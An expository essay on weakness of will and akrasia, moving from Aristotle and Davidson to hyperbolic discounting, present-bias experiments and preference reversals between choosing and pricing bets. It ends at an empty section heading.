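In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle tried to reconcile the common view that akratic people know better with Socrates' doubt that anything could overpower knowledge. He did this by distinguishing having knowledge from using it. A drunk may recite the verses of Empedocles without understanding them, and Aristotle thought strong appetite affects people in a similar way. Suppose someone believes they should avoid sweet things, that sweet things are pleasant, and that this cake is sweet. If they have a strong appetite, they connect the cake's sweetness with pleasure and eat it. They still believe they should avoid sweet things but do not apply that belief to the cake.

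Aristotle admitted that this comes close to Socrates' view. It works well for people he called impetuous, who act before thinking, but less well for those who deliberate and then act against their conclusion, whom he also counted as akratic. It does not fit Austin's calm diner.

### Davidson's three principles

Modern debate starts from a 1970 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought it certain that people act akratically and wanted to know how they could. He set out three claims, each of which looks true:

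1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, they will do *a* if they do either one intentionally.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, they want to do *a* more than *b*.
3. There are akratic actions.

The first two claims seem to imply that nobody who thinks *a* better will intentionally do *b*, which contradicts the third. Giving up the second creates a problem. Hare pointed out that if judgements of what is best had no special tie to action, ignoring them would be no odder than judging one stone to be the roundest and picking up another.

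Davidson's solution is to distinguish conditional from unconditional judgements. A holiday in Peoria is better than one in Paris in light of the cost, but worse in light of the food. Both judgements can be true because each is relative to a reason. His main point is that a judgement in light of *all* one's reasons is still conditional in the same way. A detective may think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that he is guilty.

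Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to someone looking at a cake. She judges that in light of everything, including her health, it would be better not to eat it, but that in light of how delicious it is, it would be better to eat it. From the second judgement alone she concludes unconditionally that eating it is better, and she eats it. She breaks neither of the first two principles, which concern only unconditional judgements, and she doesn't contradict herself. But she is irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to act on all the relevant reasons they have.

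Sergio Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers deny that the akratic person concludes that what they are doing is best. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and halfway through a bottle of wine the night before an early start. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Nothing suggests that Sam's judgement in favour of abstaining is only conditional, as Davidson's account requires.

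Alfred Mele rejects the tight link between judging and wanting. He argues that a want can be stronger than the person's assessment of its object warrants, for instance because the reward is close. On this view Sam can drink against his better judgement, but if a want can overpower his judgement, it is unclear in what sense he acts freely when he drinks.

### Giving up on a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers studying weakness of will had focused on the wrong failing. In his view, people ordinarily use the term for giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand feelings one expects to have later. Suppose I know I will feel lazy on Tuesday, so on Monday I resolve to run the next day. If I then stay in because I feel lazy, my will is weak, but not if I stay in because I have broken my leg.

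Weakness of will and akrasia can occur separately. A runner who persuades herself on Tuesday that rest would do her more good than running shows weakness of will but not akrasia, because she does what she thinks best at the moment of choice. Austin's diner, if he thinks he should take only one portion, is akratic but not weak-willed, because he made no resolution. In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao (2017) suggests that someone can also be strong-willed in acting against their own judgement. A man who thinks he ought to go to his brother's wedding might resolve out of spite to stay away, and keep to that all day although he longs to go.

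It is doubtful that Holton described ordinary speech correctly. He and Joshua May later tested the question in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that the everyday idea is a loose cluster influenced by several factors. The distinction is useful whatever people call it. Alison McIntyre adds that the runner who persuades herself that she need not run is often worse off than one who stays in and admits that she should be running, because the second at least still sees her reasons clearly.

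### Huckleberry Finn's better judgement

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that he ought to turn Jim in. He sets out to do it, but when the chance comes he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards thinks he did wrong. Jonathan Bennett introduced the case to philosophy in 1974. Huck's judgement was a poor summary of his own reasons, because it rested mainly on Miss Watson's supposed rights and left out his affection for Jim.

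In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always believed that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She is badly suited to the work and grows restless and sad, but she discounts these feelings. One day she quits on impulse. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because quitting fits most of her other beliefs and desires, and "an agent's best judgment is just another belief."

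Defenders of the traditional view reply that anyone who ignores their own conclusion has reasoned badly, however well things turn out. They may be right, but Huck's lie is still better evidence of what he cares about than his judgement is. Actions aren't always better evidence than judgements, since a smoker who buys another packet also acts against their judgement. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the judgement would change if the false beliefs behind it were corrected. Huck's would, because it depends on the belief that a person can be property, but the smoker's would not, because it rests on true beliefs about lungs.

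### A week of desires

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) examines how often desires conflict with goals in ordinary life. For a week, 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, about three quarters of them students, carried handheld devices that signalled seven times a day. At each signal they reported any desire from the past half hour, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep and drink.

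About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal. People tried to resist 42% of all desires and acted on 48%. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they did. This gap may exaggerate the effect of self-control, because people who didn't act on a desire may be more likely to say that they resisted it.

These figures don't measure how often people act akratically, because a goal can count against a desire without outweighing it, as health did for Jimmy. The closest cases are desires that people tried to resist but acted on anyway. People tried to resist 42% of their desires and acted on 17% of those, which is about 7% of all desires, or roughly three per person over the moments sampled. Some of these people will have changed their minds before giving in, and the figure leaves out anyone who gave in without trying to resist.

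The results also bear on Hare's and Aristotle's accounts. When people tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible", the top rating for strength, they acted on only about a quarter of them. A desire that feels overpowering is therefore poor evidence for Hare's claim that the person could not have done otherwise. Very drunk people were much worse at resisting, but they reported more conflict with their goals than sober people did, whereas Aristotle's comparison with drunkenness suggests they would notice the conflict less. Very drunk moments were rare in the study, so this evidence is thin.

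In a later study, *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) used the same method with 236 people and eight prompts a day. Participants reported a desire on 72% of 13,190 questionnaires. About 40% of the desires conflicted with a goal, and people acted on 56% of those. Again, they were more likely to act on strong desires and less likely to act on those that conflicted with a goal.

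Both studies start from desires, so they can miss cases like the teacher on the sofa, who has trouble starting something unpleasant. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* covers such cases. Of its participants' 41,461 reports, 34% included a self-control conflict. Over half of these conflicts were about getting started on something, and about a fifth were about resisting temptation.

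People who score high on self-control questionnaires do not seem to be better at resisting desires that conflict with their goals. In the Würzburg study, they had weaker desires and fewer conflicts, and tried to resist less often. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) pooled four similar datasets covering 559 people. Those with high self-control reported weaker conflicts, but they were not significantly less likely to act on desires that did conflict with their goals. People who score high on self-control look closer to Aristotle's temperate person, who does not have bad desires, than to his self-controlled person, who has them and masters them.

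### When akrasia needs a divided mind

Socrates in the *Protagoras* explains akrasia as miscounting, Aristotle as failing to apply what one knows, and Davidson in 1970 as skipping the last step of an argument. A single agent can make any of these mistakes, so none of these accounts needs more than one. Mele's account also needs only one agent, whose wants and judgements do not match in strength.

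In 1982 Davidson sought a fuller explanation, using the example of a man who moves a branch off a park path. On the way home the man worries that the branch is now more dangerous, and he goes back to replace it, although he thinks the trip is not worth the trouble. His worry is a reason to go back, but it also causes him to ignore the principle of continence, which it gives him no reason to do. Between two people, it is common for one person's mental state to cause the other's action without being a reason for it. If I grow a flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your visit, but you come to see the flower. Davidson concluded that something similar happens inside one mind, which must therefore contain partly separate groups of beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, some later writers see emotions in this way, since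 they arise and influence people relatively independently of conscious judgement. Davidson did not think the groups had to be independent agents, and the example gives no sign that they are, since it involves no planning to get around the man's judgement.

Tamar Schapiro (2021) divides the person more sharply, into a will that decides and an instinctive "inner animal" that supplies inclinations. In her view, weak-willed people fail by giving up the job of deciding and letting the animal take over, not by reasoning badly. The animal does not bargain or scheme, so the conflict is not strategic. Of all these accounts, Holton's comes closest to strategic conflict, although he does not divide the mind into parts. His two sides are the same person on different days. On Monday the runner forms a resolution in order to overcome how she will feel on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she looks for a way round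 it.

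## Hyperbolic discounting and preferences that reverse with time

Holton's runner resolves on Monday to run the next day, but on Tuesday she would rather stay in, although she has learned nothing new about running. Economists and psychologists often explain such changes of mind by how people discount future rewards, or value them less because they have to wait for them. Someone who is indifferent between £90 today and £100 in a year discounts the £100 by 10% over that year. Nearly everyone discounts to some degree, and discounting alone doesn't make a person inconsistent. Whether they still prefer their earlier plan as time passes depends on how the discount grows with the delay.

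### Why a constant rate keeps plans intact

In the standard economic model, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has a present value of

V = A·δ^D

where δ is the share of value that survives each unit of time. If δ is 0.9 per year, every extra year of waiting removes a tenth of whatever value is left. This is exponential discounting.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who draws up the best plan today generally won't follow it later if they are free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as they expected. In his model, a person has a fixed stock to consume over a period and gives each future date a weight, λ, that depends on how far away it is. They will keep to the plan only if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as both approach. For two dates a gap g apart, the ratio λ(D + g)/λ(D) must be the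 same at every distance D. If the present has a weight of 1, setting D = 0 shows that this ratio equals λ(g), so λ(D + g) = λ(D)·λ(g). The only smoothly declining weights with this property are powers, λ(D) = δ^D. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

Suppose a person has £77 to spend over three days, and their satisfaction each day grows with the logarithm of what they spend. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to the weight they give each day. If the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which fall at a constant rate, they plan to spend £44, £22 and £11. On the second day they have £33 left, the remaining days now have weights of 1 and 1/2, and they again choose £22 and £11. If the weights are instead 1, 1/2 and 1/3, they plan to spend £42, £21 and £14. On the second day they have £35 left, but they now want to spend £23.33 that day and leave £11.67 for the third. Nothing unexpected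 has happened, and they weigh a day's delay as they did before. Their preference has changed because the second day is now the present, which gives it twice the weight of the third day instead of one and a half times.

A date can matter for reasons other than its distance. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which he might value highly because it is his birthday. This preference does not make him revise his plans, because the birthday is as important to him in March as in August. Plans become inconsistent over time only when the weight a person gives a date depends on its distance and does not fall at a constant rate as that distance grows.

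Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing what is near and that upbringing teaches them to plan more consistently. He pointed to people who resolve to start saving money next month, and to the United States Army, which offered volunteers leave starting the day they enlisted. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals". The phrase fits the mathematics, since the person has a separate ranking of plans at each date, but different rankings alone do not amount to strategic conflict.

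### A drink tonight or a clear head tomorrow

Strotz did not say what curve people's discounting follows. One came from experiments on animals. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons with two sources of food divide their pecks between them in proportion to how much food each provides. Later work extended this "matching law" to how large and how immediate the rewards are. The psychiatrist George Ainslie applied it to single choices, which suggests that the value of a reward is its size divided by its delay. A reward with no delay would then have infinite value, so researchers usually add a constant. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the most common version, which James Mazur published in 1987:

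V = A/(1 + kD)

In hyperbolic discounting, a higher discount rate k means more impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of delay. Between the seventh and eighth days, its value falls only from 1/8 to 1/9 of the full amount, a loss of 11%.

Suppose someone values a drink at 60 and a clear head one day later at 100, before discounting, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. A week before the drink, the drink is worth 60/8 = 7.5 and the clear head 100/9 = 11.1, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drink is D days away, the two are equal if 60/(1 + D) = 100/(2 + D), which gives D = 0.5. Less than half a day before the drink, the person prefers it. Once the drink is available, it is worth 60 and the clear head 100/2 = 50.

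An exponential discounter can't make this switch, because the value of the drink divided by the value of the clear head is 60·δ^D/(100·δ^(D+1)) = 0.6/δ, which doesn't depend on D. If δ is above 0.6 per day, the person prefers the clear head at every distance. If δ is below 0.6, they prefer the drink at every distance, so when they drink they are doing what they had planned all week.

Economists more often use a simpler formula, which David Laibson introduced to the study of self-control in the 1990s. He borrowed it from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak of how much one generation leaves to the next. An immediate reward keeps its full value, and any delayed reward is worth

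V = β·A·δ^D

The formula is called quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, discounting. When β is below 1, any delay reduces an outcome's value by a fixed share, which economists call present bias. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the person values the drink at 30 and the clear head at 50 throughout the week, but at the moment of choice the drink's value rises to 60 and the person chooses it. The table compares the three formulas, and each cell lists the value of the drink before the value of the clear head.

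| Time before the drink | Exponential, δ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | β–δ, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12.6, 16.8 | 7.5, 11.1 | 30, 50 |
| 1 day | 48, 64 | 30, 33.3 | 30, 50 |
| Half a day | 53.7, 71.6 | 40, 40 | 30, 50 |
| None | 60, 80 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |

Under the hyperbolic formula, people can change their minds while both rewards are still some way off, but under the β–δ formula they change only when the sooner reward becomes immediate. Ainslie cites experiments in which many of the people who chose $50 after one year over $100 after three no longer chose the $50 when both payments were delayed by another three years. Nothing in either pair was immediate, so β can't explain the difference. Some economists attribute β to appetite or emotion that a reward arouses when it is close. Ainslie objects that people also reverse their preferences when little emotion is involved,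 as when they put off dull tasks, and in decisions that take longer than any arousal lasts, such as buying a house against their better judgement.

### Pigeons, snacks and boring work

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six hungry pigeons over 11 months. A peck on a green key brought two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds. A peck on a white key brought four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so a bird that took the quicker food did not reach its next meal any sooner. When D was a hundredth of a second, all six birds chose the smaller, quicker meal. The experimenters then tried values of D up to 12 seconds, and every bird came to choose the larger meal on most or all trials, having switched by the time D was 8 seconds. A bird that valued food by its size divided by its delay would switch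 when D was 4 seconds, where 2/4 = 4/8.

When the experimenters returned the delay D to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to choosing the smaller meal and two kept choosing the larger one, perhaps out of habit. The experiment shows that preferences can reverse without language or a culture that frowns on impatience. But each bird chose between two near meals in some sessions and two more distant ones in others, and could never revise a choice it had already made.

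This difference matters when the subjects are people. Someone short of cash this week might take £100 today over £110 next week, but prefer £110 in five weeks to £100 in four. If they have enough cash four weeks later, they will still choose to wait for the £110. Their answers on the first day look like a reversal, but they never change their mind. In 2015 the economist Yoram Halevy reported experiments in which people chose between sums of money and later chose again. At least half were consistent over time, but only three quarters of these had treated near and distant pairs alike. Among those who did change their minds, about half had treated near and distant pairs alike, so a discount curve fitted to their first answers would not have predicted the change.

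In *Predicting Hunger*, the study of fruit and junk food described earlier, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen unexpectedly let the participants, 200 employees of Amsterdam firms, choose again when the snacks arrived. According to Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021), about 50% had chosen fruit in advance but only 20% did so on the day.

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) used tedious work instead of food. Over seven weeks, 102 people at Berkeley transcribed blurry strings of Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week they divided tasks between the second week and the third at several rates of exchange. At one rate, each task done in the second week removed only half a task from the third. In the second week they divided the tasks again without seeing their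 earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one decision at random to carry out. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before deciding, so they knew how dull the work was. Payment for finishing the study came in the seventh week and was the same however they divided the work. People assigned about 9% more tasks to the earlier date in advance than they did once it arrived.

The same people showed almost no present bias when they divided sums of money between dates. One explanation is that people need not spend money when it arrives. A person who wants a meal out tonight can pay by card and still wait for the larger payment, so their choice reflects their cost of borrowing rather than how much they want the meal. They can't borrow an hour of tedious work from someone else in the same way.

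Choices about drinks give similar results to those about snacks. In an experiment described in Columbia University's lecture notes *Time Preferences*, thirsty people chose between some juice and twice as much five minutes later. When the smaller amount was available at once, 60% took it, but when it was 20 minutes away, only 30% did. A change in thirst doesn't easily explain this, because people would presumably be thirstier after 20 more minutes and so have more reason to want the earlier juice.

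### How large is present bias?

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies that estimated β. For money, they estimated β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food and drink.

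These averages are too weak to produce the reversal in the example. With β = 0.75 and δ = 1, a clear head tomorrow is worth 75 at the moment of choice, so the person would turn down a drink worth 60. The drink would have to be worth more than 75 for the person to choose it, and less than 100 for them to have planned against it. For money, a sooner payment would have to be worth at least 94% of the later one. Average present bias therefore reverses only plans where the two options were fairly close in value. Many people are more biased than the average, and some are not biased at all.

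Estimates of present bias also depend on how researchers run the experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles whose experiments had people divide a budget between dates. The type of reward explained the most variation in the estimates, though less after a correction for selective reporting. In the studies that used money, the estimates also depended on how soon people received the "immediate" payment.

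Experiments may also understate the bias. Many of them, including the Berkeley study, carry out only one of each person's decisions, so no single choice is certain to take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect.

### Is the curve an arithmetic mistake?

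Most evidence for the hyperbolic curve in humans comes from questions about money, such as what payment today would be as good as $50 in a year. People's answers fit a hyperbola better than an exponential curve. Researchers long attributed this to how people feel about waiting, but Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, suspected that it mostly reflects how people handle a difficult calculation. Discounting exponentially over a year in effect requires applying a monthly reduction 12 times, which few people can do in their heads.

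They tested this by removing the wait. Five hundred people answered ordinary questions about hypothetical delayed payments and a matching set in which nothing was delayed. Instead of "$50 in 12 months", the matching question offered $50 shrunk 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid at once. Arithmetic gives the value of these offers, which is $48 after one reduction, $30.60 after 12, and $1.60 after 84. Some participants received real money according to their answers, so any other valuation was a mistake that could cost them money.

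People undervalued money that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued money that shrank many times. Because these answers respond too little to the number of steps, they look like hyperbolic discounting. If someone values $50 at $44 after one step and at $10 after 84, they appear to discount by 12% for the first step but by less than 2% per step over all 84. In the questions with real delays, people's apparent annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the questions without delays, it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ formula to the answers about shrinking money, they got β = 0.85, which most researchers would have read as clear present bias.

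Further evidence links the two patterns, which could be the same size for different reasons. People who undervalued shrinking money also undervalued delayed money, with a correlation of 0.34 between matching questions. Other researchers found a correlation about as high when they asked the same people identical questions several months apart. In another experiment with 645 people, the researchers asked how sure participants were that their answers reflected what they wanted, and repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. When people were sure and consistent, the fall in their discount rate was only a tenth as large as in the other decisions. To make the sums harder for some participants, the researchers wrote $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" and set a time limit of 25 seconds. This made the discount curve steeper at short delays and flatter at long ones. The pattern was similar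 when 500 people chose between real vouchers for food deliveries.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers present bias from the shape of the curve. It also weakens Ainslie's evidence about $50 and $100 several years away, since those questions require the same kind of calculation. If a person's true discounting is exponential and the curve comes from errors, then they have a stable ranking of payments but are bad at working it out, much as Socrates thought the drinker was.

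The objection does not apply to one test with money, which moves both payments into the future by the same amount, for example by comparing a choice between today and six months with a choice between six months and a year. The gap between payments stays the same, so a person who responds too little to its length makes the same error both times. With real delays, delaying both payments by four to six months lowered people's apparent annual discount rate by three to four percentage points. With shrinking money, the same change raised the rate by about four points. People's doubts about their answers did not predict the size of the change in either the hypothetical questions or the voucher choices. Enke and colleagues conclude that a preference for immediate money exists but is much smaller than the shape of the curve suggests, which fits the average β of 0.938.

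This objection hasn't yet undermined the snack and effort experiments either. Someone choosing between an apple and a Mars bar has no repeated reductions to calculate, and the Berkeley workers faced the same rates of exchange in both weeks. Enke and colleagues think complexity may affect such choices too, but they didn't test this. The pigeons had no sums to do and learned the delays over hundreds of sessions. But a bird with a poor sense of how much longer 12 seconds is than 8 could produce a hyperbolic curve for a similar reason, so the pigeon results don't settle whether the curve reflects a preference or an error.

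### When a change of mind is only news

Strack and Taubinsky raise a different objection, which applies even to the experiments that the complexity objection does not undermine. People learn things between making a plan and carrying it out, and someone who changes their mind because of what they have learned is not inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky show that such changes need not cancel out, although experimenters usually assume that as many people will switch towards fruit as away from it.

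Suppose that on any afternoon a person has a 20% chance of feeling stuffed and preferring fruit by 5 units of utility, and otherwise prefers chocolate by 1 unit. A week ahead, a person who doesn't know how they will feel should choose fruit, because chocolate's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units. Now suppose that 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose fruit, about 50% of the total. On the day, only the 20% who feel stuffed want fruit. Everyone who changes their mind switches from fruit to chocolate, and the percentages match the Amsterdam results, although everyone in the example has consistent preferences.

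The example is contrived, since it seems odd that so many people would choose fruit in case they feel stuffed later. But Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result. Suppose that a person's options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week, and that they like each option less the further it is from their favourite. Their choices then show that they are inconsistent only if they prefer one option to another in advance and always reverse that preference when the time comes. If they sometimes keep to the plan, what they learned in between could explain the reversals. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind in which people always reversed.

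They also show how much an estimate of β depends on assumptions about news. In a made-up example based on studies of effort, a person plans to split a job equally between two weeks but does an average of 45% of it in the first. The usual method gives a β of 0.82 if the unpleasantness of work rises with the square of the amount done. Under other assumptions about what the person learns, when they learn it and how quickly work becomes tiring, the same choices give values from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean the person overvalues the future. For the Berkeley workers, any β between 0.66 and 1.12 fits, even after removing the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

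New information probably plays a large part in real reversals. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger that measured twice how far people moved towards less healthy food when the time came. The correlation between the two measurements was between 0.2 and 0.33, so lasting differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. The rest could come from how hungry they were that day and what they had eaten, among other things. Over-optimism is another possibility. Gibson and co-authors examined whether people put off work because they overestimate how much free time they will have later. Seeing their own past choices should lead optimists to change their plans, but not people who are only present-biased. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of the reversals and were consistent with optimism.

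An experimenter can separate present bias from the effect of new information by asking people to put a price on their preferences. Suppose a person says in advance that they would pay $1 to have fruit rather than chocolate. On the day, there is a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to get fruit instead, and an 80% chance that they would pay $1 to get chocolate instead. On average, they value fruit at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more than chocolate on the day, not $1. The two figures would match if the person had correctly foreseen how often they would feel each way. The method works only if the value of a dollar does not itself depend on hunger, so the payments should be small and come later. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the same idea in 2019 when they asked people how much work they would do for various later payments. Strack and Taubinsky think the method's assumptions are plausible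 in that experiment, which makes its results better evidence of present bias than a simple change of plan.

Strotz suggested trusting people to divide their resources between future dates, but being wary of choices that bring pleasure now at a later cost. He thought the Mr Smith of today was as good a judge as anyone of how to divide resources between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970. This is sensible advice if present bias causes the change of mind, because immediate pleasure did not influence the earlier choice. But if the person has learned something since making the plan, the later choice is the better guide to what they want. For example, an office worker who chose chocolate a week ago may ask for an apple today because they are full, not because they are giving in to temptation.

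## Preferences that reverse with the way a question is asked

Someone who plans to eat fruit and then asks for chocolate a week later may have become hungry or learned something in the meantime. Preferences can also reverse within an hour, when only the question has changed. In an elicitation reversal, a person ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them.

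Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets such as these:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet would earn $3.95 per play and the long shot $3.94. The researchers asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they showed the students each bet alone, told them to imagine owning a ticket to play it, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. If both answers came from one ranking, a student who preferred the safe bet should also ask a higher price for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. They rated the preferences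 they later contradicted as strongly as the others, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think the reversal happens because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough down for the odds. A 99% chance of $4 needs almost no adjustment, while a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one. The students priced the safe bets 7 cents below the bets' average winnings and the long shots $3.56 above. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the odds and the prizes directly, so neither prize is a natural starting point.

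Another experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher, but this ratio had no effect on which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not the prices they set. One participant explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the prizes when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem."

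### Attempts to explain the reversal away

Reversals caused by carelessness should go in both directions. The table shows how often people reversed their preferences in each direction in four experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic.

| Experiment | Of those choosing the safe bet, share who priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share who priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
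| Students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real winnings | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, real money | 81% | 10% |

Suppose that a share p of answers come from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people slip equally often whichever bet they prefer. Let a be the share of cases in which people both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, d the share in which they did both for the long shot, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

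p(1 − p) = (ad − bc)/((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29. No value of p allows this, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half.

The casino experiment in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) took place at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. Its 44 players, including seven professional dealers, bought their own chips. Players may have set high prices for long shots because they would rather play than sell. To check this, the researchers also asked what players would pay to avoid bets that lost money on average. If players simply liked to play, they should have offered less to avoid the riskier bet, which had the bigger possible loss. Instead, 76% of those who preferred the riskier bet in a direct choice offered more to avoid it than to avoid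 the safer one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as a problem for economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants suspecting tricks because the earlier experimenters were psychologists. In their first experiment, 56% of the people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher when their answers did not affect their earnings. The figure rose to 70% when their answers did affect their earnings.

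Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants whose preferences had reversed. One student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A dealer could therefore run a money pump on him by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back for 400, for a profit of 150 points a round. Six participants changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change anything even then.

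### Wrong prices or circular preferences?

A reversal could mean that people's prices misstate how much they want the bets, or that their preferences go in a circle. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested which was happening by adding a sum of cash to the choices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter also asks them to choose between each bet and $5. If they take the $5 over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot, which they said was worth $6. If they take the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet, their choices form a circle, because they also chose the safe bet over the long shot.

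Only 10% of the reversals in this test came from circular choices. People overpriced the long shot in about 66% of the reversals, underpriced the safe bet in 6%, and did both in 18%. So in most reversals, people's choices were consistent with each other but didn't match their prices.

Tversky had earlier argued, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), that some people's choices do go in circles. He used five bets in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He expected some people to ignore the difference of 1 in 24 between neighboring bets and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference of 4 in 24 between the first and last bets and take the better odds. Such a person prefers each bet to the next one, but the last bet to the first.

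After a trial session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight who had leaned towards this pattern. Over five weeks, each student chose between every pair of bets 20 times. One student chose the larger prize in neighbouring pairs at least 75% of the time, but chose the $5.00 bet over the $4.00 bet only 15% of the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had intransitive preferences, though the students were almost certain that they did not.

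Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that someone whose ranking changes from day to day can look intransitive without being so. In their example, a professor meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays at whichever of two offered places is nearer to where she has just taught. Overall, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Yet on any one day her ranking, by distance, is transitive.

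Changing rankings can't produce every pattern of choices, however. If P(x, y) is how often a person chooses x over y, then x ranks above y and y above z on at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of occasions. On all of those occasions x also ranks above z, so

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1

The professor only just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Tversky's student chose the first bet over the third 70% of the time and the third over the fifth 60% of the time, so the student should have chosen the first over the fifth at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. But with only 20 choices per pair, gaps like this can arise by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke the conditions by more than chance would explain. In their own experiment, with 18 unselected students who each made 818 choices, only one student did.

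Researchers still disagree about whether people have truly circular preferences. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. About a fifth of all participants were best described by a rule that weighs differences in odds against differences in prize in a way that allows circular preferences, and for most of these people the evidence against transitive models was strong. But *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) found few intransitive choices even with options tailored to each participant. If truly circular preferences exist, they probably belong to a minority. Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire can't settle the matter because each person answered only once, so a slip or a change of mind would look the same as a circular preference.

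### When an extra option makes people wait

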